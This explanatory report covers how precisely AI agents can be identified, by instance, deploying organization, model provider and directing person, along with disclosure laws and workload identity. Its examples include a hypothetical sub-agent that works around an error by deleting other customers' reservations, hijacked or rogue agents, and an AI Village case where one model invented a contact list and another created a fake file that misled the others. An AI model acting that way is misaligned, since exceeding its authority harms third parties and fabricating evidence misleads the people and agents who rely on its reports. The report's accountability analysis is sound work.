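# How precisely AI agents must be identified for different safety goals

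## What it means to identify an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out actions with little supervision, such as sending messages, browsing websites, writing and running code, or buying things. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model. Identifying an agent means linking one of its actions to a particular copy of the software, or to the people and companies behind it. Identity resolution is how precisely someone can make that link. Because several parties are behind most of an agent's actions, this precision doesn't run along a single scale from vague to exact.

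A hypothetical travel company has a purchasing agent that books hotel rooms in bulk. The company set up the agent and decides what it may buy, but another firm owns the language model inside it, runs the model on its own servers, and bills the travel company for each call. An employee tells the agent to reserve rooms in 40 cities for the summer. The agent starts 40 sub-agents, one per city, each with its own instructions and its own record of its actions. The Lisbon sub-agent hits an error in the booking system of a wholesale room supplier. It improvises a series of requests to get past the error, and in the process deletes several thousand reservations that belong to the supplier's other customers.

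If the supplier asks who did this, there are four correct answers: the Lisbon sub-agent, the travel company, the firm that runs the model, and the employee. The supplier can use each answer to do something different.

### The four levels

The Lisbon sub-agent is an agent instance: one running copy of an agent, with its own context (the text the model is working from) and its own history of actions. If the supplier can identify that copy, it can refuse its requests and keep selling rooms to the other 39. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that copies of the same system can behave differently because they have different instructions, because an attacker has hijacked one, or because one malfunctions. If the Lisbon copy read a web page with hidden commands in it, the others may be harmless. But if all 40 inherited the same bad instruction, the supplier should block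 them all. Identifying the instance doesn't show which of these happened, but an investigator will know which copy's history to read. The supplier can't get its money back from a sub-agent, which may have stopped running by the time anyone notices the problem.

The supplier needs to identify the deploying organization, which puts the agent to work and decides what it may do, if it wants money or someone to call. Here that is the travel company, which can halt all 40 sub-agents at once, explain what they were for, and pay. The supplier can suspend the company's contract or sue it.

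The model provider is the company that serves the underlying model or that released its weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model). The provider had no interest in booking a hotel room in Lisbon, but it has records of the calls to its model and can cut off the account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) lists what a provider can do once it knows which customer's agent is at fault: warn the customer, slow the agent down, suspend it or shut it off, and preserve the evidence. All of this assumes that the provider runs the model. If the travel company had downloaded the weights and run them on its own machines, the provider would have no records of the incident and no account to close.

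Finally, the directing person is the natural person, if there is one, whose instructions the agent is carrying out. The employee's name is of little use to the supplier that morning, but the employee's instructions may be very useful later, since they help to show whether the damage was an accident, carelessness or sabotage, and so whether to complain to the employer or to the police. Some agents have no directing person when they act, for instance because a timer started them. Where there is a directing person, others may share responsibility with them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, note that the employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the corporation that employs them could each be partly responsible.

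Identifying an agent correctly at one level does not automatically identify it at the next. That takes a binding, a verified link between two levels, such as the link between the Lisbon sub-agent and the travel company, and bindings are often missing. In the situation that Chocron and colleagues describe, the evidence is split between the victim and the provider. The victim sees the harmful actions but not the model account behind them, while the provider sees the account and the model calls but not what the agent did in the outside world. Neither can connect the two alone. Chocron and colleagues add that human attackers pose the same difficulty and that ordinary investigation can solve individual cases. But each case needs its own inquiry across several organizations, and they worry that agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

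Common practice makes the levels even harder to tell apart. An agent usually proves something about itself with a credential, meaning a key, token or signed statement. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organizations treat their agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If the 40 sub-agents all use the travel company's one key, the supplier can use its log to trace an action to the company but not to a particular sub-agent.

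### Other ways of dividing it up

The four levels sort answers by who or what is behind an action. Otsuka and colleagues instead sort by what a credential describes, separating the model (the trained weights), the agent (a configuration of that model, with its standing instructions and tools), the workload (the process running on a particular machine at a particular moment) and delegated identity (permission that traces back to a person or organization). This division helps engineers decide what to issue a certificate to. It is less useful to the supplier, because a certificate for a running process shows that the supplier is dealing with a known process but does not guarantee what that process will do next.

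*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, defines a "deployer" as an organization that runs AI systems for users, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among its examples. In the purchasing case, the deployer is the model provider, and a reader who takes the word to mean the travel company will misread many of the paper's proposals. The paper mentions chains in which one deployer serves a system to a second, who modifies it and serves it to someone else, but it doesn't discuss them further.

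| Level | Chan and colleagues (*IDs for AI Systems*) | Chocron and colleagues | Otsuka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | instance | model session behind the agent | workload (nearest match) |
| Deploying organization | user, or second deployer in a chain | operator | source of a delegated permission |
| Model provider | deployer | vendor | no term; "model" means the weights |
| Directing person | user | no separate term | source of a delegated permission |

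In *How to Count AIs*, the lawyers Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) instead distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal, which is roughly what the organization, provider and person levels do. Thick identity divides the AI systems themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law could penalize the unit that misbehaved. They imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and ends up inside a defence contractor's network, and they find no obvious answer to how many AI actors are involved. They think the law needs both kinds of identity, because the people who make and use agents often can't foresee or watch every decision. Thin identity alone would leave the same gap as a legal system that could punish employers but never employees.

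Instance identification does not establish thick identity. It picks out the Lisbon copy without settling whether that copy and the other 39 are one agent or forty. Nobody has to settle that question to block traffic or read a log. It matters for punishing an agent, but the case for punishment depends on agents having goals stable enough for a fine to deter them, which is still largely an assumption about future systems.

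### Identifiers and attributes

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) describes an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. The simplest format the paper considers combines a system identifier, shared by all copies of a system, with an instance identifier that belongs to one copy. On its own, the string need not reveal anything about the user. An attribute is any information about the instance, such as its past incidents, safety test results, standing instructions, or relations to other instances, including the "ancestor" that started it and the "descendants" it has started.

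If the Lisbon sub-agent carried such an ID, the identifier would distinguish it from the other 39. Attributes could link it to the purchasing agent that started it and name the travel company, the model and the firm that runs the model. In this scheme, only the instance gets an identifier, and whoever issues the ID can choose whether to include the other three levels as attributes. The scheme's designers are most reluctant to include the employee's name. They suggest that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, for example when a company's AI system works with critical infrastructure.

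Attributes also differ in how widely they apply. An incident record might cover a single copy, everything a given user has run, or every copy of a given model version. A supplier deciding whether to accept a request from a ninety-second-old sub-agent will find nothing in a record of that copy alone, but may find something useful in the two broader records. A user can also break the link between related sessions by pasting the contents of one into a new one, and the firm running the model may not notice.

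### Access, verification and retention

Choosing a level leaves three more decisions open, and arguments about agent identity often run them together.

Access concerns who may see the identity. The supplier could see the travel company's name with every request, a registrar could hold the name and give the supplier only a number, or the name could stay sealed until a court orders its release. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) stresses that linking an identity to an agent does not mean publishing it, since a trusted intermediary could hold it until someone has a good reason to ask. Accountable pseudonyms depend on this kind of restricted access. They are lasting identifiers that let others reach the holder and, under set conditions, learn the holder's name. Disclosing a name is hard to reverse, because a counterparty that has received it can pass it on.

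Verification concerns how well anyone has checked the claim. A sub-agent's written statement that it works for the travel company is easy to fake. *IDs for AI Systems* sets out four conditions for relying on an ID, which are that it arrived unaltered, its stated author issued it, it belongs to this particular instance, and the recipient trusts the author. Cryptography can help with the first three. An ID that meets all four can still contain false information, because an honest author can make mistakes.

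The identity of the person or firm behind an agent can be strongly verified even if few parties can see it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a person goes through an identity check once, then links each agent to that check by registering the agent's cryptographic key. Sub-agents that share their parent's connection to its tools inherit the link, which would spare the travel company 40 registrations. The design is meant to protect privacy, because an individual or small firm that runs an agent has a real interest in not showing its legal identity to every platform the agent uses.

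Retention is how long the identity, and the records that give it meaning, last. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Google's "no-logging" option for business customers still kept logs for 72 hours. If the model firm in the purchasing case worked on those terms and the supplier discovered the missing reservations on Friday, the firm's logs of Monday's model calls would be gone. The contract would still name the travel company, but the model firm would have no record of what led the Lisbon sub-agent to send those requests. Longer retention increases the privacy risk, because a detailed log of what agents do for people is largely a log of what those people do, and it can leak.

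These choices can be combined in any way. For example, a registrar could check a name against a passport, keep it for ten years and release it only to a court, while a website could display a name that nobody has checked or stored. AI disclosure, which tells people that they are dealing with an AI, is separate from these choices because it doesn't identify who is behind the AI.

### Three reasons to want it

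Incident tracing works backwards from a harm to its source so that someone can stop the cause, save the evidence and prevent a repeat. The supplier's problem is a small example, and the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a larger one. OpenAI's agents were responsible for the intrusion, but OpenAI and Hugging Face at first investigated it separately.

A rogue agent acts outside the authority or control of anyone responsible for it. Detecting one means finding it among a great many legitimate agents without a known harm to start from, preferably before it does damage. Sub-agents make this harder. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) noted that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another.

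State oversight is a government's ability to know which agents operate in sensitive areas and who is responsible for them, and to enforce rules on those agents. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a licensing system for agents in cybersecurity, finance or medicine, somewhat like the rules that require banks to know their customers. Oversight also gives power to whoever holds the records. A government that can use them to find a dangerous agent can also use them to watch ordinary users.

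### How the idea developed

Proposals to give agents IDs are recent, and a few researchers wrote most of the early ones. *Visibility into AI Agents* treated agent identifiers as one of three measures, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. In that paper, an identifier could point to a particular agent or merely show that some agent had taken part. *IDs for AI Systems*, from the same year, narrowed the identifier to a single instance. It recommended limited experiments and suggested that services should still admit systems without IDs. In 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* separated the ID from identity binding, which it defined as authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions.

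Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) briefly discussed identity and accountability for agents in the second update, from November 2025, to the *International AI Safety Report*, the main international survey of AI safety research. They described the available frameworks as "in early stages of development" and thought it too soon to say whether any would work at scale.

Official bodies took up the question of agent identity in 2026. In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Two months later Otsuka and colleagues judged that the draft was heading in the right direction but gave no guidance that anyone could implement. They also found that no existing standard covered an agent's identity from creation to retirement. The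 draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which announces a conference session on NIST's next steps planned for November 10, 2026. In May 2026 researchers, AI companies and government safety institutes met in Singapore. The principles for managing agents that came out of the meeting include "traceable identity", meaning that people should be able to establish which agent did what, for whom, and with what permission.

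## Disclosing that a counterpart is an AI

AI disclosure tells people only whether their counterpart is an AI. Suppose the Lisbon sub-agent had emailed a clerk at the room supplier and opened with "I am an AI system." The clerk would know that a machine wrote the message, but not whose machine, because the other 39 sub-agents, a competitor's agent and a thief's agent would all use the same sentence. Chan and colleagues point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that someone who knows they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one, and so may miss that this particular system is unusually easy to hijack.

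### What the law makes someone say

The broadest duty is in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Anyone who develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into use under their own name must design it so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are interacting with an AI system. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to systems that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime, so a police agent can work undercover. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, doesn't require the notice to name anyone. The Act calls the party with this duty the "provider," which need not be the model provider. A travel company that builds a purchasing agent on another firm's model and runs it under its own name would have this duty itself.

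This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, did not delay it, but did delay a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio, video and text, only for systems already on the market before August 2. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the makers of those systems have until December 2, 2026 to comply. Breaking the Article 50 rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

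The European Commission asks agents to disclose more than the text of the AI Act requires. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and "the person on whose behalf" it is acting. If the guidelines were binding, EU law would already require agents to name someone behind them, but they are not, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Commenting on an earlier draft, the legal publisher Conventus Law noted that the word "agent" doesn't appear in the Act, and that the Commission considered adding such concepts through the Omnibus but decided against it. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, mentions only the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The law firm DLA Piper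 (2026) still says that agents "must" disclose their principal, and cautious companies will probably do so.

The guidelines also don't specify whether "the person" means the deploying organization or the employee giving the instructions. Elsewhere they treat employees as part of the company that uses the system, which suggests that "the person" means the organization. They mention digital identity wallets as one way to verify an agent's identity but don't require proof, so an agent could apparently comply by typing a company's name.

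The duty covers only interactions with people, so calls between machines are exempt if nobody is meant to see the output. The Lisbon sub-agent would have to say it is an AI in an email to the clerk, but not in the requests that deleted the reservations. If a developer can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, the European Commission expects the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to do so.

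California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable, and they don't have to disclose whose bot it is. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a "bot" is an online account where all or substantially all of the actions are not the result of a person. An account that an employee and an agent share might not qualify.

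California requires a bot's message to disclose only that it came from a bot, but it requires robocalls to give the recipient a contact. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a later bot bill, before an automatic dialing machine plays its recording, a live human voice must give the name, address and telephone number of any business the call represents.

California's newer chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing, humanlike relationships. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must give clear notice that it is artificially generated and not human. The operator must also give a reminder at least every three hours to users it knows are minors. The notice needn't name the operator, and the law would not cover a purchasing agent.

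China comes closest to requiring a name. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a visible or audible label on much AI-generated content and a second label in the file's metadata. The metadata label must include a reference number and the name or code of the service that generated the content. An investigator with the file could therefore find the company that made the content, but not necessarily the one that deployed the agent. China's separate rules for human-like AI services are closer to California's companion law. The December 2025 draft required providers to tell users prominently that they were interacting with an AI, not a person, with pop-up reminders at first use, at each new login and when a user showed signs of dependence. It didn't require those notices to say who ran the service.

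### How the message arrives

The simplest form of disclosure is a notice to a person, such as a banner over a chat window, a label at the top of an email, or a spoken sentence at the start of a call. The European Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, with reminders where people are vulnerable or a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. It rejects several easier methods if a company uses them alone, including a line in the terms and conditions, a vague reference to an "assistant," and a distinctive tone on a phone call. An agent must also say that it is an AI when someone asks.

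A website can learn that a visitor is an AI from its user-agent string, a short text that a program sends with each web request to describe itself. An ordinary browser sends its name and version, and an agent can send its product name. This can be more informative than only stating that the visitor is an AI, since the product name often indicates which company made it. But the sender writes the string, and the web's basic rules don't stop it from sending a false one. An agent can pose as an ordinary browser, and an attacker's script can pose as a well-known company's agent. Chan and colleagues make the same point about requests that include an AI system's name, which any attacker could copy. Signed agent requests, a later technique, address this copying.

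The third route is a content label, either visible or hidden in the file. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) collects the standard "AI-generated" icons that the European Commission has proposed. A label can stay with a picture after the conversation that produced it has ended, but it describes the picture, not the sender. A person can send an AI-generated picture, and an agent can forward a contract that a human lawyer wrote. According to the Commission, the EU's marking duty also excludes source code and output that only machines will process, so a script that an agent writes to break into a server need not carry a mark.

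### Working it out from behavior

Disclosure depends on the agent or its maker being willing to disclose. A service that doesn't want to rely on this can try to infer automation from behavior, such as how fast a visitor clicks, whether the mouse moves in unnaturally straight lines, how many pages the visitor opens in a minute, or whether hundreds of accounts follow the same sequence of steps. It can also set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Chan and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs detect non-humans but don't identify them. Detection therefore gives the service the same yes-or-no fact as disclosure, but it can be wrong in either direction. Someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability may look automated, while an agent that controls a normal browser at a normal pace may not.

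Conversation is no longer a reliable way to tell whether a counterpart is an AI. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then decided which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most working agents aren't instructed to imitate a person, and five minutes of small talk differs from a task such as booking a hotel. Still, the study shows that an operator could hide an agent from people in a short chat using a model that is now old.

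There is less evidence about whether services can recognize agents from their actions. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a trade-press account of a November 2026 webinar, reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of people who work in IT and security, 68% of whom were unable to distinguish what an AI had done from what a human had done. The speaker who cited the figure works for Indicio, which sells digital identity credentials and benefits if the problem looks serious. A survey also can't measure how often a well-equipped website would misidentify visitors. Services could instead ask visitors to prove that a human is present, but then every human visitor would have to provide proof.

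### What a service can do with the answer

A service that knows only that a visitor is an AI can still apply rules to AIs as a class, such as slowing them down, keeping them out of some areas, counting their requests, or sending their larger orders to a human for review. Airlines have chosen different rules. According to Biometric Update, United said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorized third-party agents after seeing unintended purchases, account changes and exposed sensitive information. Delta lets agents book through customers' own logged-in accounts and holds the customers responsible.

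Class-wide rules treat every agent alike, however well it behaves. The Indicio webinar gave the example of Sarah, a traveler who gives her household assistant the login to her frequent-flyer account so it can watch fares. One night the assistant spends 120,000 of her miles without her permission. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account. A ban on agents would have stopped a hijacker, but it would also stop Sarah from using her own assistant. Without a ban, the airline can see that the miles are gone but not who gave the order, and being told that the visitor was an AI wouldn't help it find out.

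Disclosure lets a recipient count AI requests but not the agents that sent them. For example, a supplier that receives 4,000 disclosed AI requests in an hour can't tell from the disclosures whether 40 agents sent 100 each or one agent sent them all.

Disclosure also does not provide anyone to contact, a way to stop the agent at its source, or a party to hold responsible. The room supplier could protect its remaining reservations by refusing all automated requests for the afternoon. But it would lose the business of every other travel company's agents, and the Lisbon sub-agent could continue at another supplier. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July 2026, when it knew that its intruder was an AI but did not know whose it was.

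### The case for stopping there

The civil-liberties argument for AI disclosure is that it reveals very little about the user. Someone might use an agent to ask a clinic about an abortion, contact a journalist, or look for a lawyer before leaving a violent spouse. If the agent discloses only that it is an AI, it doesn't reveal who that person is, and the service has no name to leak or hand over. The Commission's guideline on naming the person behind an agent could expose them if an individual's agent had to give a name before asking a question. Disclosing only that an agent is an AI can still disadvantage users, since a service may treat agents worse than people, and some users rely on agents because of a disability.

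Enforcing disclosure can bring the privacy problem back. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) analyzes an early version of the state's bot law, which would have required online platforms to take reports of undisclosed bots from users, respond quickly, and report regularly to the state's attorney general. To answer a report, a platform has to decide whether the account holder is human, and the easy way is to ask for identification. People could then lose their anonymity because a stranger accused them of being a bot. The legislature removed the platform duties before passing the law.

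The main objection to relying on disclosure is that dangerous agents won't disclose. A fraudster already breaking the law has little reason to comply with a labelling rule, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can delete the instruction to disclose. I find this convincing for deliberate attackers, but many agents cause harm without anyone intending it.

The travel company never meant to delete anyone's reservations and had no reason to hide that its agents were AIs. If it had built them to disclose this by default, the Lisbon sub-agent would probably have kept doing so while it malfunctioned.

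Widespread disclosure can also make an undisclosed agent more likely to be an attacker. Suppose a website gets 1,000 automated visits a day, 10 of them from attackers who never disclose. If no legitimate agent discloses either, 1% of the undisclosed automated visits are attacks. If 90% of the legitimate agents disclose, there are 109 undisclosed automated visits, and about 9% of them are attacks. If 99% disclose, the share is about half, and it becomes reasonable to challenge every undisclosed agent. But the website first has to distinguish those agents from human visitors, which is the detection problem again. An attacker can also avoid the challenge by sending a well-known agent's user-agent string, unless the website can verify it.

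## Telling one agent instance from another

A supplier that receives 4,000 disclosed AI requests can tell 40 agents from one busy agent only if each running copy has its own identifier. Whoever issues those identifiers must first decide what counts as a separate copy.

Each person has one body that distinguishes them from others, but agents have nothing equivalent. Hardware can't identify an agent, because a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world, as Arbel and colleagues point out. The model's weights can't either, since thousands of agents may run on the same ones. Otsuka and colleagues also reject behavior as a sign of identity, because an agent may act quite differently when it gets the same prompt twice. And copying an agent produces two agents with an equal claim to the same past.

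### Context and initial user

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues define an instance as a context window plus an initial user. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, so an instance is roughly one chat session with one person. They chose this definition so that an ID would cover whatever could affect the agent's next action. That includes earlier events in the same session, but not normally events in another session, unless the two sessions interact or change something they share, such as a bank account. The Lisbon sub-agent's error is therefore a reason to distrust its next request but not, by itself, to distrust the Madrid sub-agent.

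Regenerating a reply creates a new instance. If the employee dislikes the purchasing agent's first plan and asks for another, both plans follow from the same conversation, and software that keeps both could continue them separately. Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID, linked to the original. The record should also show when the branches split, because they share all the history before then.

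A copied context is a branch too, even if the text is identical. Suppose a colleague of the employee pastes the Lisbon sub-agent's whole history into a new session. The copy is a new instance because it has a different initial user and can act while the original carries on. Any hidden command in the history is copied too, so the new instance's record needs to name the original. Reloading a saved session is almost the same operation, since the computer again feeds old text to a model. For a reloaded session, though, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the old ID so that past incidents stay attached to it.

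Agents with persistent memory are a harder case, which the short definition does not address. Under that definition, an agent that saves notes, shuts down, and resumes the next day with an empty context window would count as a new instance. A fuller definition in the same paper uses the history of interaction instead of the context window, which would let the agent remain the same instance.

Neither version deals well with memory that several agents share, because one agent can then affect another without contacting it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, an experiment in which agents have their own computers and memories but share files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and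 the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it. When agents share memory, a record has to include which stored notes each agent read and which agent wrote them.

A model upgrade changes the system but not the session. If the model firm replaces its model while the Lisbon sub-agent is halfway through its bookings, the user and the history stay the same. Chan and colleagues would change the part of the identifier that refers to the system, but the part that refers to the instance can stay. The record must give both model versions and the time of the switch, or an investigator may test the new model for a mistake the old one made.

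A sub-agent is a separate instance because it has its own context window. Under the fuller definition, its initial user can be a program, so the Lisbon sub-agent's user is the purchasing agent, whose own user is the employee. The sub-agent's record has to name its parent, or the record can't be used to trace the sub-agent back to the employee.

Once these links exist, the exact boundary between instances matters less. A supplier who can follow a link from a copy to its original will find the original's incidents whether the two are defined as one instance or separate ones. Without links, the incidents the supplier sees depend on the definition.

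### Partial identifiers

Many common labels narrow down which agent is meant but don't single one out. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a preprint from October, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) define the difference formally. Take a domain, such as one marketplace, and write v(a, x) for the value of attribute a for agent x. The attribute is an identifier if v(a, x) exists for every agent x in the domain and v(a, x) ≠ v(a, y) whenever x and y are different agents. It is a partial identifier if at least two agents share a value. Their main example is a hash of the model's weights, a short string that changes if the weights change. Two agents that run on the same release of a model have the same hash.

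Suppose 500 agents are buying from the room supplier on the day of the deletions. Of these, 200 run on the same model as the Lisbon sub-agent, 40 use the travel company's key, and 6 are booking rooms in Lisbon. Each attribute alone matches several agents, but only one agent matches both the key and the city. Combining the two works only while the travel company has one sub-agent per city. If the Lisbon sub-agent starts a helper, two agents match, and the supplier can't tell them apart.

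The formal definition can test a labelling scheme, but it assumes we already have a list of distinct agents, so it can't determine whether a regenerated reply adds a second agent to that list.

### Issuing an identity to a running process

Data centers already run large numbers of programs that start and stop automatically and have to prove their identities to each other. Many data centers use workload identity, in which the platform running a program (the workload) confirms what it is. The usual example is SPIFFE, an open standard that predates today's AI agents. Uber, Stripe and Netflix use it, according to *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity protocol for agents.

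SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, software that implements the standard, issues an identity. If the travel company ran each sub-agent as a separate process on rented cloud machines, the steps would be:

1. An engineer registers an identity and lists the properties a process must have to receive it, such as the software package it runs or the system account it runs under.
2. The platform starts the process. A SPIRE helper program on the same machine has already proved to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud provider.
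3. The process asks the helper for an identity, without presenting a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, looks up its properties and compares them with the registered list. This check is called attestation.
4. If the properties match, the helper hands over a short-lived credential, preferably a certificate with a private key. CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* gives its default life as one hour, after which a thief can't use a stolen key.
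5. The process presents the credential to other services, which can log the identity beside each action.
6. When the process ends, it stops requesting new credentials and the last one expires.

Letting a credential expire may not be enough to retire an agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends that a company also delete the agent's identity and pass the deletion on to every connected system. Otherwise the agent's permissions could remain after it is retired.

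An API key is a fixed string that works for whoever holds it until someone cancels it, so 40 sub-agents can share one. When an agent logs in with an employee's user account, the log usually records its actions as the employee's, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. With workload identity, the platform checks the process and then issues the credential, so nobody has to give the process a secret in advance. The credential proves only what the process is. SPIFFE leaves permissions to other tools, as *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes, so it wouldn't have stopped the Lisbon sub-agent from deleting reservations.

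SPIRE identifies a workload by matching its properties, which may not single out one instance. If 40 sub-agents run the same package under the same system account, they could all receive the same identity, which would be another partial identifier. Reid and colleagues, in guidance that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026, recommend persistent IDs that distinguish individual instances, including otherwise identical peers and sub-agents. IDs for a model or a type of agent are too coarse for this. The travel company could register a distinguishing property for each sub-agent, or have its platform add an instance number to every log entry. That number can stay in the log for years, even though each credential lasts an hour.

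A single credential can also cover several instances, because one process may handle several sessions. A session that resumes on another machine gets a new credential but remains the same instance. Ramil and colleagues point out that SPIFFE verifies the machine or software container, not the weights running inside it.

Tying each action to an instance takes a further step. *aiAuthZ* (2026) observes that existing systems bind identity to a workload, session or token, not to each call an agent makes to a tool. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, proposes separate IDs for the agent, its owner, the session, the task and each action. Every signed record would include a hash of the agent's previous record, so removing a record from the middle of the chain would be detectable. But a signature shows only that the signer vouches for a record, so a false entry made at the time of the action would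 still pass. The proposal is one person's Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months, not an adopted standard.

Workload identity is also most useful inside one organization. The supplier can't inspect the travel company's machines, so it has to trust that company's checks. Connections to the wider web are also unfinished. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the method for using SPIFFE with OAuth, a common system for granting access to web services, was still a draft in November 2026.

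### Ancestors and descendants

Suppose each of the 40 sub-agents has its own ID, but the IDs aren't linked. The supplier sees which ID sent the deletion requests and blocks it. The supplier can't tell from the IDs that the other 39 sub-agents have the same parent, so if the purchasing agent's instructions caused the problem, the supplier may find out only when the Madrid sub-agent hits the same error. An engineer at the travel company can match the blocked ID to a process, but may have to guess from timestamps what started that process.

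With links, the Lisbon sub-agent's ID includes the purchasing agent as its ancestor, and the purchasing agent's record lists all 40 descendants. An investigator can read the instructions that the purchasing agent gave and check whether all 40 sub-agents received the one that led to the deletions. The supplier then knows whether to block every sub-agent or only the one in Lisbon.

The links also help with stopping agents. If the travel company shut down only the purchasing agent, its sub-agents might continue booking rooms unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that a parent agent pass the shutdown signal to its sub-agents. They also recommend time limits, so that an orphaned sub-agent eventually stops by itself, and caps on how many sub-agents can run at once. Both still work when a link is missing.

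Links between agent instances will often be missing, because a platform can easily record a link only when it sees one agent start another. In a hypothetical case from Chan and colleagues, a scammer's agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies to make phone calls, and police trace the sub-agents' IDs back to the original agent and its user. But the scammer could choose companies that don't issue IDs, or run the agents himself. When users break links by pasting text into new sessions, a cooperative platform could restore some of those links by looking for similar text across each user's sessions. But it would have to inspect all of those sessions, which Chan and colleagues think may be appropriate only in high-stakes areas.

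Even complete links and logs won't always identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many actions that are each reasonable on their own. For example, if each of the 40 sub-agents reserved 100 rooms while it compared prices, together they could leave the supplier with nothing to sell. The logs would identify all 40, but none of them would have made the decisive mistake.

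### The limits of an instance ID

An instance ID doesn't identify anyone responsible for the agent. Even if the Lisbon sub-agent's ID were unique and properly verified, the supplier would have nobody to call. This problem already exists in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. One of its registration methods lets any program obtain an ID that isn't linked to a developer or company, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients. Hood would require every request to carry both the owner's ID and the agent's, and would have servers refuse any that don't.

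An instance may also last only minutes. Otsuka and colleagues note that some agents exist for a single tool call and end sooner than an ordinary login session would. Blocking an instance's ID achieves little if its parent can start a replacement with a new one. In Arbel and colleagues' home-internet story, the FBI arrives three months after the network changes, when some of the agents involved no longer exist. By then, an ID is useful only if someone has kept the records that go with it.

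Long-lived instances create a privacy problem. If Sarah's household assistant shows the same ID to an airline, a pharmacy and a newspaper, the three can combine what they know about her, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people across websites. Chan and colleagues add that businesses and political campaigns could try to influence an assistant they recognize in order to influence its user. The assistant could show each site a different ID, while the company running it keeps the list that connects them. But then sites having trouble with the same assistant couldn't tell on their own that it was the same one, and would have to report the trouble to the company.

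## Identifying the model and its provider

The room supplier has good reason to identify the firm that runs the model, because that firm can cut off the Lisbon sub-agent even if nobody at the travel company responds. Three questions are easy to confuse: which model produced the action, which company served that model (ran it and returned its output), and who trained it. In the purchasing case, one firm both trained the model and serves it. In other cases, the "model provider" may be two companies, or one that nobody can identify.

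### Where the answers diverge

| Arrangement | Which model produced the action? | Who served it? | Who trained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model the customer requested, if the host is honest | The developer, or a cloud company that sells access | The developer |
| Reseller or wrapper | The advertised model, or a cheaper substitute | Often a company the reseller doesn't disclose | The developer of whichever model ran |
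| Fine-tuned open-weight model | A modified version that may have no public name | Whoever runs the machines | One party trained the base model, and another may have modified it |
| Product that routes between models | Can change with each step | Can change with each step | Can change with each step |

The supplier can identify a well-known hosted model and still contact the wrong company. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, so the supplier could correctly trace a deletion to an OpenAI model and then ask OpenAI about a customer whose account is with Microsoft.

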